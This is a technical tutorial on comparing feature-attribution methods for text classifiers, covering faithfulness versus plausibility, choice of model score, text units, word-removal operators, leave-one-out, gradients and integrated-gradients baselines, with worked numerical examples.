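# Comparing feature-attribution methods for text models: LIME, Shapley-value estimates and tests of faithfulness

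## What an attribution claims and when it is faithful

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. An attribution gives each part of one input a number meant to measure how much that part contributed to one output. For a text model, the parts are tokens, words, phrases or sentences. If a model labels a film review positive, an attribution might give 0.4 to "funny", 0.1 to "film" and −0.2 to "long". Software usually displays these numbers as coloured highlights over the text. Different techniques often produce different numbers for the same review and model, and users have no obvious way to choose between them.

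### From tokens to a model score

A text classifier sorts texts into classes, such as positive and negative reviews. It splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The layers of a neural network then combine the embeddings, so that the representation of "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it. The last layer computes one number, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add to 1. If z_k is the logit of class k, the probability of class c is e^(z_c) divided by the sum of e^(z_k) over all classes. If the logits are 2 for positive and 0 for negative, the probability of the positive class is e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88.

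An attribution explains a single number, the model score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define it as the score the model assigns to the class it predicts, such as that class's probability or logit. They hold the class fixed when they feed the model altered versions of the text, because otherwise an alteration that changed the predicted class would also change which class's score is measured.

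Some classifiers need no attribution method. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) opens with one, a logistic regression that ignores word order, gives each word a coefficient and adds up the coefficients of the words present. Those coefficients are an exact attribution of the logit. In a classifier fitted to film reviews, "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" had large positive coefficients, but so did "animated" and "spielberg", and "seagal", the surname of a martial-arts actor, weighed more than "failure". A neural network has no such list of word coefficients, because the effect of each word depends on the words around it, so an attribution method has to construct one.

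Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, would class the result as local, because it concerns one input rather than the model's general behaviour, and post-hoc, because an outside method computes it after the model has produced its output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, separate attribution from causal analysis of features, which concerns how a prediction would change under an outside intervention. An attribution of 0.4 to "funny" applies to one model and one sentence, so it is not evidence that funny films earn better reviews.

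### The families of methods

Perturbation methods alter the text and record how the model's score changes. Leave-one-out removes one unit at a time. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes many random sets of units and fits a simple linear model, called a surrogate, to the resulting scores.

Shapley methods, of which the SHAP family is the best known, use a rule from cooperative game theory. They credit each unit with its marginal contribution to the model score, averaged over all the orders in which the units could be added. The number of orders grows so fast with text length that these methods nearly always estimate the average, and even the estimates take a lot of computation on long texts, as *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

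Gradient methods need access to the model's internals. They compute how steeply the model's score changes as each token's embedding changes slightly. Integrated Gradients, a widely used version, adds up these gradients along a path from a baseline input, such as a row of padding tokens, to the real input.

The families of attribution methods overlap. KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear regression, much as LIME does, to estimate Shapley values. According to Sarpong and Commey, every method makes assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent or which altered texts count as close to the original. Two methods can therefore give different results because they measure different things.

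*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compares LIME, KernelSHAP, another SHAP variant, leave-one-out and random scores on the same 100 inputs to a model with under a billion parameters. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers have also applied token-level attribution to decoder-only language models, which write text one token at a time.

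### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model does with the input, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) urged researchers to evaluate the two separately, because much of the literature conflated them.

An attribution can seem convincing to readers and still misdescribe the model. Suppose a classifier gives the positive class a probability of 0.92 when a review contains an exclamation mark and 0.40 when it does not, regardless of the words. For "A warm, funny film!" it outputs 0.92. One attribution gives 0.30 to "funny", 0.22 to "warm" and zero to everything else. Another gives 0.52 to the exclamation mark and zero to every word. Both add up to 0.52, the difference between the two probabilities, so their totals don't show which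 is faithful. Deleting the exclamation mark lowers the probability to 0.40, while deleting both adjectives leaves it at 0.92, so the second attribution describes the model correctly. Most readers would still prefer the first, because a person asked to justify a positive label would point to the same adjectives. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) makes the same criticism of highlights on words that a classifier ignores, which suggest an influence that does not exist.

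Real classifiers have also relied on punctuation, though less completely. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, trained a classifier built on BERT, an early transformer model, to label tweets as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. Gradient-based attributions, pooled over the misclassified tweets, ranked the colon among the leading tokens once the researchers excluded words from a hate-speech lexicon. The exclamation mark appeared only when they also traced influence back to words in the training tweets. They then tested both marks by replacing them with a mask token. This changed the predicted label in 11.1% of tweets containing colons and 7.6% of those containing exclamation marks, compared with 1.8% when they masked a random token.

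When an attribution looks odd, the highlights alone can't show whether the model is behaving oddly or the attribution is wrong. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a sentiment classifier whose attribution highlights "the" and "a" but not "awesome" and "great". The model may really use the function words because of some accident in its training data, or it may use the adjectives, in which case the attribution is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should exclude human judgement, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. They also exclude human-provided correct labels, because a method should be able to explain a model's mistakes, and labels pull the evaluation towards what the model ought to have done.

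The mix-up matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a convincing but false explanation may be worse than none. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to put little attention weight on "he" and "she" while still using gender in its predictions. Anyone who treated the attention weights as an explanation would have wrongly concluded that the model had no gender bias.

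The word "faithful" is ambiguous. Jacovi and Goldberg use it to refer to the model's reasoning process, while Shanklin and colleagues use it to refer to the model's behaviour for a particular input. Most tests measure behaviour, which only partly reveals the process. Lyu and colleagues point out that two sorting algorithms can return identical lists by entirely different procedures. A test that only alters words and records model scores cannot distinguish such a pair. This limit is tolerable for attributions because a list of numbers over words does not describe the computation.

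The list can be read in several ways. The 0.4 on "funny" may mean that the model score will fall by about 0.4 if the word is removed, or only that "funny" outranks "film" or is one of the few words that determine the decision. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the attribution itself does not settle which reading is correct, so its user has to choose one before anyone can call it accurate. This is one reason why definitions of faithfulness disagree. Faithfulness is also unlikely to be all or nothing, because an attribution compresses the model and loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call for judging faithfulness by degree, so that a method may be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

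### Agreement, description and help

Comparisons of attribution methods tend to mix up three questions: whether two methods agree, whether either describes the model, and whether either helps a person. Evidence on one of these questions settles little about the others.

Agreement is the easiest to measure. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) ran LIME, Integrated Gradients and three related methods on 500 test texts from each of five datasets. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On DistilBERT, a small transformer, the average was 0.11, leaving out comparisons between a method and its own SHAP variant. Ties aside, that means two rankings agreed on the order of about 55 pairs in 100, where chance would give 50. On an older recurrent network the average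 was 0.43. Neely and colleagues did not conclude that the methods had failed. A ranking reflects only a small part of what a model does, and several different rankings may summarise it equally well. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) likewise finds no reason to assume that there is a single ideal explanation on which good methods should converge.

High agreement would not prove much either, since two methods could both highlight "warm" and "funny" in the invented review even if the model did not rely on those words. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) checked attributions by intervening directly on the language model GPT-2 Small. They studied features inside the model rather than words, so they could switch a feature off or amplify it and watch the output. They concluded that agreement between attributions should not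 replace such a check. They also found that how well a method ranks features by importance is separate from how well it identifies the direction of their effects.

An attribution is faithful if it describes the model, and this can be tested only against the model's behaviour. The usual tests delete the top-ranked words, or delete all the others, and measure how much the model's score changes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for faithfulness. The attribution must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs altered in the same way. Ordinary classifiers often fail the second condition because they weren't trained on sentences with missing words.

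User studies can test whether an attribution helps people. In *CafGa* (2025), ten participants used an interactive tool to build attributions over word groups they chose, and in 64% of later comparisons participants rated these human-made explanations the most helpful. Such ratings measure what people like. An explanation can also improve people's performance at a task without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions.

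A study with a known answer is a better test. Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted misleading cues, such as particular first names, in the training reviews of a film classifier and asked nine graduate students to find them. The students identified the cues 31.6% of the time with Integrated Gradients highlights, 47.0% with highlights on the most influential training reviews, and only 3.7% with those reviews unhighlighted. The sample was small, and some of the students' success came from entering their own texts and watching the output, which they did about 22 times on average in the Integrated Gradients condition.

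### Who needs the answer, and in what order to look for it

Developers need faithfulness above all when they are looking for spurious cues, which go with a label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from MNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In the data, the word "never" goes with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86, but a model trained on the data may or may not have learned this association. To find out, Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model edit each cue out of the text while preserving the meaning, and measured the shift in the classifier's probability. The edits confirmed 9 of 10 candidate cues for BERT but only 6 for RoBERTa, a closely related model. RoBERTa was unaffected by cues for "contradiction" that BERT relied on, a difference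 that an attribution that merely looked sensible would have hidden.

An auditor has the related job of checking reasons an organisation has already given. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the principal reasons, and under the official interpretation of the rules these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The inputs here are entries in a credit file rather than words, but attributing a decision to them raises the same difficulty. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. A Shapley method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either half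 of the combination would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons named. Before testing the notice, the auditor therefore has to decide what "principal" means. If it means the largest share of the total, the notice is accurate, but if it means the most useful thing to fix, the notice is poor guidance.

Developers and auditors can compare methods fairly by first having every method explain the same model score, divide the text into the same units, remove units by the same rule and work within the same limit on model calls. If these conditions differ, a difference in the rankings may have nothing to do with the methods. The next step is to run each method with several random seeds, alongside simple baselines such as leave-one-out and random scores, so that sampling noise is not mistaken for disagreement. If the rankings still differ, the cause needs to be found before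 the methods are scored, since both rankings may be correct about different properties of the model. Deletion tests can then score the methods, but those scores also need checking, because the tests give the model broken sentences, and its response to a broken sentence may reveal little about how it handled the whole one.

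## Setting the same conditions: score, text units and word removal

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) offer a way to separate attribution methods from the settings they run under. They describe 26 methods, including LIME and SHAP, by three choices: how a method removes features, which model behaviour it explains, and how it summarises each feature's influence. The choices are independent, so the researchers could combine them to create more than 60 new methods. A fair comparison keeps the removal rule and the explained output constant and varies only the summary. Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley estimates are then different summaries of the same model's outputs.

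Toolkits make these settings easy to overlook. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) combines the original LIME code, a variant of SHAP and gradient methods from the Captum library. Anyone comparing methods in such a toolkit has to check the settings of each component.

### The value function and a four-word review

Let S be the set of text units that a method keeps. The value function v(S) is the model's score after the method removes all the other units. When S contains every unit, v(S) equals the score for the original text. Covert and colleagues also require that v(S) not depend on the removed units. Blurring an image does not meet this condition, because a large object such as a mountain remains visible.

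An invented review is short enough to show the whole function. A classifier reads "Brilliant, superb, wonderful, funny", and the model score is the probability of the positive class. The units are the four words, and the removal operator deletes a word along with its comma. The score is 0.50, plus 0.36 if at least one of the first three words remains, plus 0.10 if "funny" remains. That gives 16 outputs:

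| Kept from the first three words | Score without "funny" | Score with "funny" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| brilliant | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| superb | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| wonderful | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| brilliant, superb | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| brilliant, wonderful | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| superb, wonderful | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| brilliant, superb, wonderful | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Any one of the first three words adds 0.36 without the other two, but adds nothing if either of them is already present. This is an interaction, meaning that the words' joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. "Funny" adds 0.10 in every row.

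Real reviews contain similar redundancy. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in some random starting values. The two models in a pair made nearly the same predictions but often got different attributions. They suggest this could be because several words in a review may praise the film and so support the same class.

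A four-word text needs only 16 model calls. A 20-word sentence has 1,048,576 possible sets of words, so for longer texts a method has to use a small part of the table.

### Probability, logit or log-odds

Probabilities are easy to read but cannot rise above 1. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), rise whenever the probability p rises and have no upper limit. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) gives these reasons for using them. A fall in log-odds from 1 to −1 lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27, but an equal fall from 5 to 3 lowers it only from 0.993 to 0.953. A word can therefore have a large effect on a confident classifier's log-odds and still get a small attribution on the probability scale.

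Gradients also shrink as the target class's probability, p, approaches 1. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) shows that the softmax function multiplies the gradient of the target class's logit by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. In the four-word review, "funny" always adds 0.10 to the probability. In log-odds, it adds 0.41 when it stands alone (from 0 to 0.41) but 1.36 when a word of praise is already present (from 1.82 to 3.18). A Shapley method averages each word's contribution over all orders of adding the words. This gives each of the first three words 0.12 and "funny" 0.10 on the probability scale, but 0.68 and 1.12 on the log-odds scale. Both calculations are exact and use the same 16 outputs. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also found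 a different order of important features after rescaling log-odds attributions to probabilities.

The logit of a single class can also be misleading because it can change while the class's probability stays the same. If removing a word lowers the logits of two classes from 2 and 0 to 1 and −1, the first class's logit falls by 1, but its probability stays at 0.88. The log-odds avoid this problem because they compare the class with the others. They equal the class's logit minus the logarithm of the sum of e^z over the other classes' logits z. With two classes, this is the difference between the logits.

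Experiments have not established a single best score. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* tested KernelSHAP on models with planted rules. When either of two triggers was enough to determine the answer, explaining log-odds recovered the interaction in 89.3% to 100.0% of cases, compared with 57.1% to 82.1% for probabilities. When the rule required both triggers, the two scores did about equally well. Explaining log-odds also improved faithfulness, but the study measured that improvement in log-odds, which may have favoured this score.

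Results on images are mixed. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that switching from probabilities to raw logits worsened its method's results in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, although the ranking of the competing methods stayed the same. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), methods that integrate gradients did better with logits, while methods based on class activation maps, a technique for image networks, did better with probabilities. According to the same paper, researchers often fail to distinguish logits from probabilities.

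For confident text classifiers, log-odds are the better default, with probabilities as a second analysis when readers need effects in percentage points. Researchers can compute both from the same model calls if they save all the logits. Saving the logits also avoids the infinite log-odds that result when software rounds a probability to exactly 1.

A few studies instead explain the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares this with explaining the top class's score. When the model is wrong, the two approaches explain different things, because the loss is based on the correct class and the top score belongs to the class the model chose.

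### Tokens, words or phrases

A tokeniser may split a rare word into several pieces. Attributing to tokens follows the model's own input. Attributing to words gives results that people can read, avoids inputs containing half a word and saves model calls. A sentence of 20 words that splits into 28 tokens has 256 times as many possible masks at the token level. *The Query Channel* (2026) argues that, with a fixed number of model calls, splitting text this finely may limit how well a method can recover a faithful attribution.

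Larger units reduce the problem further. *More Than Words* (2021) found that SHAP results varied less between repeated runs when the units were sentences instead of tokens. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020) also favours sentences and calls the choice of unit crucial and often overlooked. However, a sentence's attribution cannot show which of its words mattered.

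Grouping can also change the ranking. Leave-one-out gives 0.10 to "funny" and zero to each of the first three words of the review, because when one of the three is removed, the other two keep the score at 0.96. If the three words are grouped as one phrase, removing it lowers the score from 0.96 to 0.60, so the phrase gets 0.36 and outranks "funny". Adding the three separate zeros would not give 0.36. It is therefore safer for methods that remove text to remove whole words than to score the pieces of each word and combine the scores.

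Some methods produce token scores, which then have to be combined into word scores. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) adds up the SHAP values of all the tokens whose characters overlap a word. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) also uses the sum, because summing preserves the total of the SHAP values. *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum score among a word's tokens.

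Suppose "unmissable" splits into three tokens scoring 0.10 each, while "great" is a single token scoring 0.20. Summing the token scores ranks "unmissable" first, with 0.30, but taking the maximum ranks "great" first. Summing can favour words that the tokeniser splits, while the maximum discards negative evidence. For example, tokens scoring 0.30 and −0.25 have a sum of 0.05 but a maximum of 0.30. However, *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) found the same overall trends with either rule when combining token scores over whole examples in a prompt. Sums are the natural choice for Shapley values because their total is meaningful, and rerunning the analysis with the maximum shows whether the ranking depends on the rule.

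Gradient methods give each token one number for each dimension of its embedding, so these numbers must first be combined into a single score. Taking their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) loses the sign. Multiplying each number by the matching embedding value and adding the products keeps the sign, but positive and negative terms can cancel. Zafar and colleagues found that the second rule did much worse in most of their deletion tests, so a poor result for "gradients" may be due to the rule used to combine the numbers.

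### Five ways to remove a word

**Deletion** cuts the word out, closes the gap and runs the shorter text through the tokeniser. Deleting "superb" from the review leaves "Brilliant, wonderful, funny". The method works with any model that accepts text, but it moves every later word to a new position and can change the grammar. Any change in the score therefore reflects these side effects as well as the missing word. The side effects may be small when only one word is removed. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) deleted single tokens on three datasets, and the accuracy of their BERT classifiers fell by 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points.

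**Placeholder tokens** keep the other words in place. The software replaces each token of the removed word with a mask token, a padding token or the token for unknown words. BERT's general pre-training includes the mask token, because the model is trained to predict hidden words, but the task training of a classifier built on BERT normally doesn't. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the extreme case of a classifier trained to label single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word always produces the same input, and the training data contain nothing about how to label it. The output and every attribution calculated from it then depend largely on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights.

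*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) nevertheless recommends mask tokens for large language models and claims that they do not produce out-of-distribution inputs. This claim is doubtful for decoder-only models, which do not learn by filling in masked words. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* treats the placeholder as a symbol foreign to such models and also tests deletion.

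Replacing characters instead of whole tokens can also change the number of tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) examined tests that replace letters in a DNA model's input sequence with "N". For DNABERT-2, replacing 20 to 50 letters multiplied the number of tokens by 1.28 to 1.67. The number stayed the same for a second model, which reads one letter at a time. The drop in score therefore measured something different in each model.

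**Attention masking** blocks a token's influence on other tokens without changing the text. In each layer of a transformer, every token collects information from other tokens in proportions called attention weights. Masking sets the weights on the removed token to zero, so other tokens get no information from it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses this operator because deletion shifts token positions and requires tokenising the text again. Masking needs access to the model's attention mask, which a commercial service may not offer.

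**Zero embeddings** replace the removed token's embedding with a row of zeros. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) does this by multiplying each embedding by its mask value, which also allows fractions such as 0.25 and lets gradients pass through the mask. When the classifier combined the outputs for all the tokens, the mask had to be applied to those outputs as well. A zero vector may still carry information, because the model has not learned to treat it as a missing word. Some researchers instead use "zero" to mean token number 0 in BERT's vocabulary, which is the padding token and need not have an embedding of zeros.

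**Replacement words** keep the sentence natural by putting other words in the gap. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, introduced the best-known version for text. Their example is "It's also, clearly, great fun." Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers the positive probability from 0.979 to 0.890, a large effect for a comma. Input marginalisation works as follows:

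1. It masks the token and has BERT give every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap.
2. It keeps the candidates with a probability above 0.00001.
3. It puts each candidate into the sentence and runs the classifier.
4. It averages the classifier's outputs, weighting each by the candidate's probability.
5. It subtracts the log-odds of this average from the log-odds of the original output.

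The average is Σ p(w | context) × f(text with w), divided by Σ p(w | context), where w is a candidate and f is the classifier's probability. In the example, the candidate "not" would lower the output to 0.457, but BERT gives it a probability of only 0.002, so it hardly affects the average.

The method takes a lot of computation. Even with only the ten most likely candidates per gap, the number Pham and colleagues used, trying every combination for three missing words would take 1,000 classifier calls for a single value of v(S).

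### When the replacement restores the word

A good language model often predicts the missing word correctly. In tests by Pham and colleagues, BERT did so about 49%, 60% and 65% of the time on their three datasets. If BERT gives the original word a probability q, the average includes the original output with weight q. On the probability scale, the attribution is then (1 − q) times what it would be if the average covered only the other candidates. In "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the attribution for "hot" cannot exceed 0.0003, however heavily the classifier relies on the word. Pham and colleagues worked in log-odds and saw the same pattern. They randomised the classifier's final layer three times, and the attributions for "hot", "air" and "balloons" still stayed near zero.

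A defender of replacement could answer that "hot" adds almost no information once the reader has seen "air balloons". Covert and colleagues support the principle behind this answer, arguing that averaging over the removed features, given the ones that remain, is the only removal rule consistent with the standard axioms of probability. A near-zero score for "hot" is right if the attribution should measure the information a word adds to its context, but misleading if it should show whether the classifier uses the word, which is what a developer looking for spurious cues needs to know. Sarpong and Commey note that averaging over what the context makes likely gives the same result as substituting values regardless of context only when the features are independent, which the words of a sentence are not.

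The way words are removed also affects any later test of the attributions. Kim and colleagues tested their method, input marginalisation, by replacing its top-ranked tokens with BERT's suggestions, and it beat erasure with padding and unknown-word tokens. On the same film-review dataset, Pham and colleagues added leave-one-out with plain deletion and ran the test with both BERT replacements and deletion. They measured the area under the curve of the classifier's falling probability, where lower is better. Input marginalisation scored better than leave-one-out with BERT replacements (0.492 against 0.507) but worse with deletion (0.473 against 0.424). Each method beat the other when the test removed words in the same way as the method did.

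No removal operator is neutral, so a comparison should use the same one for every method and then repeat the whole run with another. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deletion, attention masking and mask tokens. This reduces dependence on any one operator, but separate results would show where the operators disagree. Deletion is a reasonable first choice for short texts and for models that accept only text, and attention masking is a reasonable second choice where the model allows it. Hase and colleagues found that some operators produce less unusual inputs than others, but that training the classifier on texts with missing words helped much more.

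Integrated Gradients removes no words, so it fits this scheme only in part, but its baseline can still match the removal operator. If both use zero embeddings, the attributions add up to the score of the full text minus the score with every word removed, which is the same total that a Shapley method divides among the words.

### Settings to record before the first run

- **Model and score:** the model version, the class, and whether the score is a probability, logit or log-odds. Save every logit.
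- **Units:** tokens, words, phrases or sentences, the tokeniser, and the rules for combining word pieces and embedding dimensions.
- **Removal:** the operator, its treatment of commas and spaces, and the baseline for Integrated Gradients. For replacement words, add the language model and the cut-off for candidates.
- **End points:** the scores with all units kept and with none, which are 0.96 and 0.50 for the four-word review.
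- **Budget and seeds:** the number of model calls per text and the random seeds.

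## Simple reference methods: leave-one-out, gradients and random scores

A comparison of LIME with Shapley estimates should include some simple methods that need fewer model calls, to show whether the extra calls improve the attributions. Leave-one-out takes one call per word plus one for the whole text. A gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and random scores take no calls.

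### Leave-one-out

If N is the set of all units in the text, leave-one-out gives unit i the score v(N) − v(N without i). On the four-word review, the scores are 0, 0, 0 and 0.10, because when one of the three words of praise is removed, the other two make up for it. The scores add up to 0.10, although removing all four words lowers the output by 0.46. Each zero correctly describes the effect of removing one word, but the zero for "superb" doesn't mean that the model ignores it.

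When words affect a score only in combination, leave-one-out gives them too much credit. Suppose a score rises by 0.30 only if "not" and "bad" are both present. Removing either word lowers the score by 0.30, so the method credits each with 0.30, for a total of 0.60.

A second pass can expose redundancy by keeping one word at a time and subtracting the score of the empty text. For the review, this gives 0.36, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.10. "Superb" gets 0 from leave-one-out but 0.36 here, so its effect depends on the other words, while "funny" gets 0.10 from both. However, one-word texts are even less like the training data than texts with one word missing.

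In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) used leave-one-out to find words that misled sentiment classifiers. They erased each word and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, so a negative score meant the prediction improved without the word. In the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", the word "skip" scored −0.83. They also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted class. This search can find redundant words, but it needs reinforcement learning, which takes more computation.

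### The gradient and gradient times input

Words are either present or absent, so the four-word review needs a smooth version before it can have a gradient. Let a, b, c and d stand for "brilliant", "superb", "wonderful" and "funny", with 0 for absent, 1 for present and fractions in between:

F(a, b, c, d) = 0.50 + 0.36[1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)] + 0.10d

When every variable is 0 or 1, F reproduces the 16 outputs of the original table. Its slope with respect to a is 0.36(1 − b)(1 − c), and its slope with respect to d is always 0.10. At the full review, where all four variables equal 1, the gradient is (0, 0, 0, 0.10).

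These scores equal the leave-one-out scores because F is linear in each variable when the others stay fixed, which makes the slope equal to the change from removing the word. Real networks are curved functions of their inputs, so the two methods can give different scores.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that a gradient can miss an input's effect on the output. Their example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output by 1.

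Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of the input. It is modelled on a common way of interpreting linear models, which multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value. In the smooth review all four inputs equal 1, so the multiplication changes nothing and the words of praise still get zero.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids the flat region by averaging slopes along a straight path from the baseline x′ to the actual input x. For input i, the score is:

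IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

α is the distance travelled along the path, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The baseline is zero, so all four variables of the smooth review equal α along the path. The slope for each word of praise is 0.36(1 − α)², which falls from 0.36 to 0 and averages 0.12. Each of the three words of praise therefore scores 0.12, and the fourth variable scores 0.10. The scores add up to 0.46, the difference between the outputs for the full review (0.96) and the baseline (0.50).

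Software replaces the integral with an average over m points, usually α = 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. Too few points can change the ranking:

| Steps | Each word of praise | "Funny" | Sum | Shortfall from 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 78% |
| 5 | 0.086 | 0.100 | 0.359 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.103 | 0.100 | 0.408 | 11% |
| 50 | 0.116 | 0.100 | 0.449 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.118 | 0.100 | 0.455 | 1% |

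One step gives the same result as gradient times input, and with five steps "funny" still ranks first. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is too far from the correct total.

Passing this check shows that the integration is accurate, but not that the total is divided correctly among the words. Sarpong and Commey show that every smooth path between the same two end points gives the same total. Raising a from 0 to 1 first, then b, c and d, gives scores of 0.36, 0, 0 and 0.10, which also add up to 0.46. Averaging each word's score over all such orders gives its Shapley value, which here matches integrated gradients.

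Integrated gradients and the Shapley value do not always match. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight path from the baseline to the input, x₁ is the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives it the whole change of 1, while the Shapley value gives each variable 0.5. They regard the choice between these answers as somewhat subjective.

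### Why real networks are less tidy

Tokens are discrete, so a text classifier has no variable that turns "superb" up or down. In *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out that gradients can reach back only as far as the embeddings. In the base version of BERT, each token's embedding has 768 numbers, and the path from a zero baseline scales them all up together. Half of the embedding for "superb" is generally not the embedding of any word, and nothing in training controls the model's gradients there, yet those gradients count towards the word's score. "Brilliant" and "superb" also have different embeddings and positions, so they may get different scores even if the complete words are interchangeable.

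Extra steps may not help either. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted tokens that determined the label, then measured precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted. On BERT, integrated gradients from a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient times input in all nine combinations of dataset and planted rule, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. One possible reason is that BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size before its first attention layer, which may undo much of the shrinking towards zero. Integration sometimes helped on a recurrent network. For example, precision rose from 0.35 to 0.67 when the label depended on two tokens appearing together in a film review.

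Gradient times input also produces scores that fail to add up to a transformer's output. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) examines the method layer by layer to find the parts of the model where this happens.

### Choosing a baseline

Common baselines for text are a zero vector, the average embedding, and the embedding of the padding, mask or unknown-word token. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector because unimportant words tend to have small embeddings after training, though they acknowledge that an all-zero input is not valid text. Zhang and colleagues note that shuffling the input, a standard baseline for DNA sequences, may produce ungrammatical text.

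The choice of baseline can matter more than the number of steps. In the BERT experiments by Bastings and colleagues, explaining logits on short film reviews with one planted token gave a precision of 0.29 with a zero baseline, 0.71 with mask tokens and 0.79 with padding. When the order of two planted tokens determined the label, padding fell from best to worst at 0.14, while zero scored 0.31 and mask tokens 0.71. Mask tokens matched or beat zero in all nine combinations when explaining logits, but did worse than zero in five of them when explaining probabilities, even at 1,000 steps.

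The baseline also determines which parts of the text can receive credit. Sarpong and Commey work through f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Each feature gets 0.5 with the baseline (0, 0), but with (1, 0) the first gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second changes along the path. Any token that is the same in the baseline and the input likewise gets zero. Keeping the start and end markers in the baseline is therefore a simple way to prevent credit from going to them instead of the words.

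If the comparison explains the logits of a BERT-style classifier, mask tokens are a sensible first baseline, followed by a second run with a zero baseline. If the rankings differ, the report should include both rankings rather than only the one that looks better.

### Turning a gradient vector into one number

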